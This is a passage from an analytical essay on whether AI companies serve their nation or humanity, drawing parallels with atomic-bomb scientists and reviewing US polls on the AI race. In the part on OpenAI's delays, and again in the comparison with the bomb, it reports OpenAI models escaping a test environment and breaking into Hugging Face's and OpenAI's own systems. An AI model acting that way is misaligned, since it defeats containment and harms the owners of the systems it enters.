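A second reading is that the nation has replaced humanity in the companies' aims. Biddle observes that the word "humanity" never appears in OpenAI's March 2025 proposals, and that the company never tried to reconcile its support for American security with its claim to work for the whole planet. He also points out that a market defined as the world minus China and its allies leaves out more than a billion people. These were fair criticisms in 2025. OpenAI has since tried to reconcile the two commitments, and how much patriotism it expresses depends on its audience.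 It expressed the most in a filing to a president who wanted dominance, and almost none in principles that Altman addressed to the general public. If the company had really put the nation in humanity's place, it would probably be more consistent.

The third reading is that companies appeal to patriotism for commercial ends, which would explain why their language changes with the audience. A former OpenAI employee told Biddle that the company was "sucking up to the administration" and based its internal decisions on how it could win, not on humanity or national security. Another source thought closeness to the government was partly a way to avoid nationalization. Both are anonymous insiders, and the publication they spoke to is suing OpenAI over copyright, so their claims need support from elsewhere.

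Some of that support is in OpenAI's filings, where the company argues for three policies it would profit from. Lehane describes the world in sales terms, as a "Total Addressable Market" and a "Serviceable Addressable Market". State legislators had proposed 781 AI bills at the time, and he cites China as a reason to free AI companies from state laws and to let them keep training on copyrighted work. In October, OpenAI (2025) argued for more American power plants by pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51.

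Jacobin (2025) adds a financial motive, arguing that OpenAI spends far more than it earns and hopes military customers will help fill the gap. NonZero Newsletter tried to test the commercial explanation by giving ChatGPT three companies' submissions to the White House. ChatGPT ranked OpenAI's first both for stressing the need to beat China and for seeking government support. This is weak evidence because it rests on a chatbot's reading of three documents, and because a company that sincerely feared a Chinese victory would also ask for help.

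### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

Because all three readings predict patriotic statements, the companies' conduct is more informative, especially when it costs them something.

| What a company does | Lead is a means to benefiting humanity | Nation has replaced humanity | Flag serves the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up sales to protect its country's lead | Likely | Likely | Unlikely, unless it expects a larger reward |
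| Slows down to spare people abroad a risk, at some cost to its country's lead | Likely | Unlikely | Only if the risk also threatens the business |
| Refuses a profitable government request because it would harm foreigners | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Stops competing in order to help a safer foreign project | Likely, if the project shares its values | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Withdraws its support if its government abandons democratic limits | Likely | Unlikely | Only if support no longer pays |

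Anthropic's decision to cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party belongs in the first row. It counts against a purely commercial motive, although a company also has business reasons not to serve firms that might copy its models. It can't show whether Anthropic cares about humanity or only about the United States and its allies, since either concern would support it.

The dispute with the Pentagon fits the last row better than the third. Anthropic gave up a government customer to keep limits that it thought democracy needed, which suggests that its support for American power depends on how the government uses that power. According to the article reposted by index.vn, the clash boosted Anthropic's brand, and downloads of Claude surged. But Amodei could hardly have counted on this when he was facing threats from the Defense Department, and a company that cared only about money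 would more likely have signed.

OpenAI's dealings with the United Arab Emirates count against its claim to be spreading democratic AI. Biddle reports that Stargate's backers include the government of Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy. When he asked how this fitted the company's values, OpenAI hardly answered the question, referring him to an article in which Lehane wrote that the company worked with American officials to ensure high standards of security and that "authoritarian regimes would be excluded". OpenAI is more candid in its later principles, where it concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment may matter in such cases. The partnership is easier to explain by American strategy or OpenAI's need for money than by a concern for democracy.

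OpenAI's delays are the best evidence in its favor. Not For Private Gain cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its work on its next model, Astra, and took steps to slow training. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Each delay slightly reduced the American lead and made people everywhere somewhat safer. However, the escaped models had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, so a company concerned only with its business might also have paused work.

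OpenAI has not yet had to act on its promise to help a rival. OpenAI could make the promise more credible now by confirming that a foreign project can qualify and naming an outside body to judge when one does. A company that valued an American lead only as a means to an end should have no objection in principle, at least if the project were in another democracy.

In none of these cases did a company openly refuse its government for the sake of people abroad. New rules have made such a refusal harder. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June 2026 barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on unless the government approves first. If a company learned that the military was using its model to harm foreign civilians unlawfully, it could protest or decline to renew the contract, but it could not switch the model off without that approval.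 A company that wants to protect outsiders therefore has to negotiate the limits before it signs, as Anthropic did for Americans.

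## Scientists torn between country and humanity, from the atomic bomb to AI

After an AI company agrees to a project, its researchers can still refuse to work on it, object to it or tell outsiders about it. Physicists had the same choices in the 1940s. Many justified joining the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, as defensive because Nazi Germany might build one first. After helping to make a weapon that endangered both their country and the rest of the world, they had to decide what they owed to each.

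### When the fear of a German bomb ended

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. But Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had enabled Germany to invade Poland. Still, thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that this purpose betrayed an ally. By the end of the year it was evident that the Germans had given up on a bomb, so he asked to leave.

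The intelligence chief at Los Alamos answered with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily show that agents had made up the conversations in it. He still had to agree to tell nobody why he was leaving and to pretend the reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and spent the rest of his academic career in medical physics.

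Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Others told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Saving American lives was at least a new reason connected with the war, but people who stay because of curiosity or ambition will stay no matter what happens to the rival, even if they joined because they feared it.

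At the project's Chicago laboratory, a committee under the German-born physicist James Franck tried to influence how the government used the bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote five weeks after Germany's surrender that fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for the work. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan, roughly as follows:

1. Secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts.
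2. The United States couldn't corner the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union was too large to have none.
3. Having more bombs than anyone else wouldn't make the country safe. A rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American cities were easy targets.
4. So only an international agreement could protect Americans, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed.

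Franck and colleagues suggested showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, they added an argument based only on national interest. If an arms race was bound to start once the world learned of the bomb, the United States should keep it secret for longer and build up its stockpile first. Both arguments count against attacking Japan, but the second also counts against a demonstration, because that would start the race too. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Army censors inked out a sentence of the report and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand".

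One committee member, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, also wrote to President Truman. In July 1945, he and 69 co-signers declared in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that Germany's defeat had "averted" the danger of an atomic attack on America, and argued that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint". They asked the president to rule out using the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

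In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard explains why he made a purely moral case. Many Americans, he writes, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest would have put the Germans' lives at risk. He argues that the scientists had less excuse for silence because they risked only their superiors' displeasure. The petition did displease them. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's text, found archival lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. He thinks officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

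Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, refused to sign. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He did not think anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and suggested that using the bomb in combat might even convince people that the next war would be fatal. His main reason for refusing was that scientists had no special right to say how the bomb should be used just because they happened to have built it. He thought the people as a whole should decide, so scientists should press only for an end to secrecy.

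This is a reasonable view of what experts may decide in a democracy, but it does not cover July 1945, when the public did not know about the bomb and the government was about to use it. Szilard thought the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because nobody else outside the government could object. He seems right on this point, since a petition leaves the decision with the president and so takes no power from the voters.

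### Sharing the secret, with and without permission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that the bomb made national secrecy dangerous to everyone. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memorandum he sent the American and British governments in July 1944. In it he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the two governments to consult their allies, including the Soviet Union, before anyone used the bomb. He proposed that every country then open its science and its major industrial plants to international inspection.

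Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's idea in September 1944 and agreed to have his activities investigated. He kept lobbying American officials in private until 1950, when he published his case as an open letter to the United Nations. He thought the countries that led in atomic science should make the first offer, since they had the most valuable information to share. He also left room for national ambition, but in his open world a nation would assert itself only by what it contributed to the common culture and how well it helped others.

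Bohr's plan needed the consent of Stalin, who ruled by secrecy and would have had to reveal far more than the Americans. Bohr conceded that the plan might appear utopian, but he never gave away a secret to bring it about.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and become a British citizen in 1942, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union because he believed it was building a new and better world. He was making a value-superiority claim for a country that was not his own. According to *Klaus Fuchs confesses* (Fuchs, 1950), he meant at first only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but they asked for more. He thought the worst thing he had done was to give them the design principle of the plutonium bomb. Later, after meeting English people of all kinds, he began to hold information back, and he last passed any on in early 1949. Fuchs described himself with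 the phrase "controlled schizophrenia", as quoted by Nuclear Secrecy. His colleague Hans Bethe stressed that Fuchs had worked very hard for the Americans, the British and the Russians alike.

Theodore Hall, an American, was 19 and the youngest scientist at Los Alamos when he contacted the Soviets in 1944. The Nation reports that by that summer he feared the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, which is what Groves had told Rotblat in the spring. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. The biographers Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel say he was the first to describe to the Soviets how to set off a bomb by implosion. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

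Hall's reason was agent-neutral, since he thought that a monopoly would make any country dangerous, including his own. A republican who objects to domination would have some sympathy with this. But the depression he feared never came, and the FAS, an American scientists' association, noted in 1994 that the West did not use its monopoly for a preventive war and that the spies may have saved the Soviet program about two years. Hall could not have known this in 1944, so it doesn't show that his fear was foolish. The better objection is that he made a decision for the whole world on his own at 19, in favor of a dictator whose intentions he could not know. He also got nothing in return, whereas Bohr wanted to trade information for inspections, which is impossible once the other side already has the information.

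### The failed plan of 1946

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the closest scientists came to achieving Bohr's aim. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, did much of the drafting. He and the other consultants doubted that a promise to outlaw atomic bombs would give anyone security. They proposed that an international agency take over only the dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and making plutonium, and leave other research to nations and private laboratories. A country that opened its own plutonium plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for. In return, the United States would have to disclose technical information.

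The American negotiator Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations that June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks stalled by the end of the year. In 1948, Oppenheimer wrote in *The Open Mind* that nothing in the American proposals justified "a troubled conscience". But each side was asking the other to accept a period of weakness, and Stalin had already ordered a crash program in August 1945. The scientists had turned a private idea into official American policy, which was more than Szilard achieved, but the policy depended on trust between the two governments, which the scientists could not create.

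### The hydrogen bomb in Washington and Moscow

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 revived the defensive claim, with the Soviet Union as the new rival. Teller wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic one. That October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, met to advise the US Atomic Energy Commission on the proposal. All eight members present opposed the effort, though they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years.

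The same report called for more atomic weapons, including smaller ones for the battlefield, so the scientists were not refusing to arm their country. Oppenheimer and five others argued that the hydrogen bomb's dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". An American hydrogen bomb would not stop the Soviets from making one, and if they used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. Holding back would therefore make Americans only a little less secure. In such a case, even people who allow much partiality should agree that the stakes for everyone come first.

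Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately and more severely. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", and said its use would deny the dignity of a human being "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". Oppenheimer's group wanted the United States to hold back unconditionally, but Fermi and Rabi were readier to make American restraint depend on what the Soviets did. They proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop such bombs, and thought instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

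Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the Americans exploded the first one in 1952. Officials took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed building it. Herbert York later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. He had no obvious motive to side with the committee, since he had run one of the laboratories that developed these weapons.

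On the Soviet side, Andrei Sakharov twice declined to join the atomic project because he wanted to stay in fundamental physics, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. He joined the hydrogen bomb work in 1948, when the government recruited his mentor's group. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, he recalled that he had no doubt then that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the world balance of power. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes his later remark that his position had been "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, with the countries' names exchanged.

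Each man's work made the other's argument more convincing. Both could legitimately claim to be acting defensively, so this didn't require either to be dishonest or especially nationalistic.

Sakharov began to change his mind because of the harm done by nuclear testing. From 1957 he felt responsible for radioactive fallout, and he estimated that every megaton exploded in the air would cause thousands of unknown deaths and illnesses around the world, whichever country set it off. In 1961 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that new tests would restart the arms race. Khrushchev told guests at a dinner that he would be "a slob" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The next year Sakharov threatened to resign over a large test that he thought technically useless. The minister told Sakharov he was free to leave, and the test went ahead.

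Sakharov had one probable success, a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1962 he passed on a friend's suggestion to ban all tests except those underground, which would prevent most fallout and avoid a dispute about detecting underground explosions. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban, and the two superpowers agreed to one in 1963. Sakharov claimed only that his initiative might have helped. In 1968 his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the authorities removed him from secret work.

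Sakharov also changed his mind about his country. He first thought that the Soviet state was a model for others, and later that all governments were about equally bad. As a dissident he decided that this "theory of symmetry" needed correcting, because a closed, expansionist dictatorship was like a cancer cell among normal ones, though he still saw much truth in the theory. His judgment against the Soviet state is good evidence in one respect, since loyalty and self-interest would both have pushed him the other way. Yet he always held that building the Soviet bomb had been necessary.

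### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, including Rotblat, published a manifesto that asked governments to renounce war. They wrote as members of the human species rather than of any nation. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, starting a series of conferences that continues today. Participants spoke privately and as individuals, so they could explore ideas their governments were not ready to propose.

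Scholars disagree about how much this achieved. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and similar contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to accept the test ban and, later, limits on missile defenses. He adds that this influence depended on access to a few leaders and could vanish when they changed their minds or lost power. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives mass protest more of the credit for nuclear restraint. In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection edited by Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, historians show that governments on both sides watched the meetings and tried to use them. For example, Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

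Rotblat and the Pugwash organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The scientists' contribution was probably to keep a line of communication open and supply workable ideas that governments adopted when they had their own reasons to.

### How well the precedent fits AI

| | Bomb scientists | AI researchers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Governments, during or just after a world war | Mostly private companies, some with military contracts |
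| Secrecy | Criminal penalties for disclosure | Mostly company confidentiality, with official secrecy for classified work |
| Freedom to leave | Rotblat could leave, but could not say why; Sakharov could not refuse a transfer to a weapons center | Staff can resign, and competitors will hire them |
| Foreign staff | Many were refugees or foreigners, and the authorities suspected some of them | Many are foreign nationals, and a government order briefly cut those at Anthropic off from its newest models |
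| Source of the danger | Mainly use in war, and fallout from tests | Misuse, and loss of control, which could begin during development |

AI researchers have more freedom to act than the physicists did. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, made Sakharov a transfer offer that sakharov.space describes as impossible to refuse. An engineer at OpenAI or Google can leave, give reasons in public and find work elsewhere the same month. But leaving achieves less if a rival company takes over the work or hires the engineer to do it. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the Manhattan Project, so his example is better evidence that one person can act consistently with their reason for joining than that doing so changes the outcome.

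Employees of AI companies have not always been free to speak, however. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks.

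An appeal to "our country" is awkward when some of the scientists are foreign, as they were on the atomic bomb project and are in AI laboratories today. Fermi was Italian by birth, and Franck, Szilard and Teller had left countries that were now enemies of the United States. Fear of Hitler could motivate them more easily than American patriotism could. An AI laboratory that justifies its work by the national interest is asking a Canadian or Chinese colleague to help a country that may one day exclude them.

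The largest difference is timing. Physicists could build the bomb as a deterrent and argue about its use afterward, as Franck and Szilard did, because a stored bomb does no harm until it is used. Some at Los Alamos put off the argument until after the first test, which left them three weeks before Hiroshima. If AI systems could escape control while their makers are still testing them, there may be no time to argue between building them and the harm they do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Researchers who think loss of control is a serious risk therefore need to object earlier than Szilard did.

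They also can't expect the defensive claim to end as clearly as it did in 1945, when Germany surrendered. It is much harder to say when China has stopped racing toward AGI, or whether it ever started, and a claim with no agreed end can justify continuing the work indefinitely. A researcher who works on advanced AI because of China could write down now what evidence would change her mind. Rotblat had a test of this kind and applied it when most of his colleagues did not.

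### The petition of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint request to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171 on the website of the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its argument has four steps:

1. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results.
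2. Society may therefore need the option to buy time.
3. Competition puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down alone.
4. The world has no technical or political tools for slowing everyone at once.

The signatories therefore ask Washington to "support an international effort" to develop those tools. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

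This reasoning describes an assurance problem, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. It doesn't mention American leadership, and a Chinese or Brazilian researcher could accept every step. Signatories added their own reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, said an American-backed effort mattered for "the liberties of the free world" as well as "the prosperity of all", which combines an appeal to democratic values with concern for everyone.

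The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told the magazine that so much agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. According to the article, slowing down is difficult because officials and companies fear that doing so alone would hand the lead to China, and because about 40 percent of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, responded to the concern about China by citing the Manhattan Project and warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic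 risks.

Szilard's petition never reached the president, while some signatories of the 2026 petition speak to the White House. But their employers' support makes the newer petition weaker evidence of conscience. Szilard asked the government to give up a specific use of the bomb, against the wishes of the people he worked for. The 2026 petition committed its signatories to nothing, and a company can sincerely want a treaty while finding the lack of one a convenient reason to keep developing AI. Talks between the United States and China since then have produced no way to slow AI.

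Some critics want the companies to start without waiting for government action. John Schulman of Thinking Machines made this argument in his comment on the petition. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to supplement government action by immediately negotiating a pacing agreement and letting third parties verify it.

Employees have sometimes forced a company to give something up. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted the list of forbidden uses that it has since dropped. Staff who want to slow the automation of AI research could promise to stop working on that automation once a stated number of their counterparts at rival companies, ideally including Chinese ones, had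 promised the same. Nobody would then have to give up their country's lead alone, and the promises would show how many of the 1,171 would make a sacrifice.

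## What the public wants: national lead, safety or cooperation

AI researchers can petition their government to slow the race, but elected leaders also have to consider what voters will accept. Surveys are the best evidence of that, and most come from the United States. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Which wish looks stronger depends a good deal on how the pollster words the question.

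### How much Americans want to lead

In late June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) highlights the 43 percent who answered "extremely" or "very" important. The full breakdown, in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), is 22 percent extremely, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, and 22 percent not too or not at all important.

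Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 and reported a much higher figure than Pew's headline result. Vigers and Lall write in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The headline figures differ mainly because Pew's left out people who called leadership "somewhat" important. With them included, Pew's figure is 77 percent.

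RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 to rate how important American leadership in AI is to the US national interest, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent gave it a 6 or higher and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest the country must win. That conclusion is too strong, because the question mentioned no trade-offs. People who would like their country to come first, other things being equal, can give a high score without deciding what they would sacrifice for it.

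Support for a national lead looks weaker when people can reject the idea of a race. American Compass (2026), an advocacy group that wants to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov survey 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress, while 32 percent called winning the race very important and 18 percent somewhat important. The last two figures add up to 50 percent, although the group's summary gives 54. The gap between this result and Pew's 77 percent may also reflect the wording, since "winning the race" sounds more combative than being a leader.

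Pew found large differences by age. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over. Pew also asked which country is more advanced in AI, and the answers don't fit a simple story in which people want a lead because they fear being behind:

| Group | US leadership extremely or very important | China more advanced than the US |
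|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 30% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 43% |
| Men | 50% | 31% |
| Women | 36% | 41% |

Only 12 percent of Americans think, correctly, that their country is ahead in AI. Democrats and women are more likely to think that China is ahead, but less likely to think it matters much whether the United States leads. They may see less danger in a Chinese lead, or they may care less about coming first, but Pew's questions don't distinguish between these explanations.

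### When a lead has a price

Some pollsters ask people about trade-offs. Gallup asked them to weigh safety rules against the speed of development, without mentioning a rival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults that Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, included a similar question.

Three other surveys mentioned a rival country. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll.

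| Survey | What people could choose | What it might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, 2025 (Balara) | Careful development to manage risks to the US | Less speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
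| Change Research, 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules for AI | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down to lower the risk from AI | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Mentioning China in a poll question does not by itself turn people against caution, since the Fox News result is about as lopsided as Gallup's. But voters in the Fox News poll could choose care without accepting that China would overtake the United States. The Politico question came closer to forcing that choice, and opinion split, even though 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters were particularly likely to put the U.S. lead first. In the Change Research survey, Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose stricter rules, but more of them still favored the rules than opposed them.

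Because of the words "possibly" and "potentially", someone who thinks safety rules would hardly slow American companies can choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. None of the five questions specified how much of the lead would be lost or how much safety would be gained, so the answers can't show how much of the lead people would give up for a given gain in safety.

An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, gives a more direct measure of the effect of mentioning China, because it asked the same people the same question twice. Before they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, 19 percent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Afterward, 33 percent did, though half still preferred limits. A reminder about China can change a fair number of minds, but a short survey can't measure how long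 the change lasts. A campaign that reminded people of the risks of AI might reverse it.

Other pollsters ask about each goal separately. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar priority but disagreed more about competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

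Few people want to slow AI development without limit. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published on September 18, found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent thought companies should temporarily stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

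Support for safety does not show concern for the rest of the world, since even a nationalist who gave foreigners no weight would want AI to stay under human control. The Fox News question described the dangers as risks "to the U.S." To learn how much people care about outsiders, a pollster would have to ask about a policy that is good for Americans but dangerous for others, and none of these surveys did.

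### If another country builds AI weapons first

Gallup came closest to testing what happens when every nation may favor itself. In its 2025 survey, it asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, which can act without a person directing them. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 percent were in favor and 48 percent against. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

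This looks like the assurance problem. Suppose Chinese opinion followed the same pattern. While neither country was building the weapons, neither government would have majority support for starting. But once either country started, or people believed it had, a majority in the other would want to follow. The two publics could therefore support mutual restraint or an arms race, depending on whether each believed the other country was building the weapons.

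But only some people changed their answers. Most either supported the weapons before Gallup mentioned other nations or opposed them afterward, and the totals changed by about 14 points. Many respondents may also have been thinking of foreign weapons from the start, since 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. If so, the first question didn't really measure what Americans would want if every nation held back.

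Gallup also did not ask whether another country would be justified in building the weapons if the United States had built them first, so its poll doesn't fully test whether people apply the same standard to other countries. A person who said yes to both questions would be a universalist nationalist in McMahan's sense. Someone who said yes only for the United States would need a further reason, such as a belief that Americans would use the weapons more responsibly. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general, so we can't tell whether a French weapon would have changed as many minds as a Chinese one.

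The word "develop" may also hide some disagreement. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted it to research them but not deploy them. When the pollster mentioned defending against enemies who might use such weapons, 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them even if it chose not to deploy them. That figure is high partly because the question asked people to agree with a statement that already contained a reason. But many Americans seem to want the ability to respond to a rival without being the first to use the weapons. Republicans were more divided than the overall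 figures suggest, with 48 percent saying the country must develop these weapons to stay ahead of adversaries and 34 percent wanting to ban them.

### Cooperation with allies and with China

Gallup's 2025 survey also asked how the United States should develop its AI. Forty-two percent of respondents preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent preferred working independently. The broad coalition had the support of 58 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans, but even among Republicans only 19 percent wanted the country to work independently.

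These answers support an alliance like Amodei's entente better than a treaty with China, because every option excluded China. Someone who chose the broad coalition might want to share AI with half the world or to build a stronger alliance against China.

Surveys about relations with China in general suggest some willingness to cooperate with it. In July 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans whether the country should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that 57 percent chose cooperation and 40 percent chose limiting China's power. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of the others wanted cooperation.

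Americans' feelings toward China have warmed but remain cool, rising from an average of 26 out of 100 in 2024 to 39 in 2026. Pew found the same trend, along with sharp divides by party and generation (Clancy 2026, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*).

People who want better relations with China may still want to keep AI from it. In the American Compass survey, 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation with China, and only 12 percent wanted a hard line, yet 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Half of Democrats supported the ban, but only 39 percent of Generation Z (those born between 1997 and 2006) did, a rough figure based on 122 people. None of these questions covered an agreement to slow down AI, which Americans might welcome even while refusing to sell chips. They might also doubt that China would keep such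 an agreement. In the older survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4 percent had a great deal of trust that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an agreement on AI.

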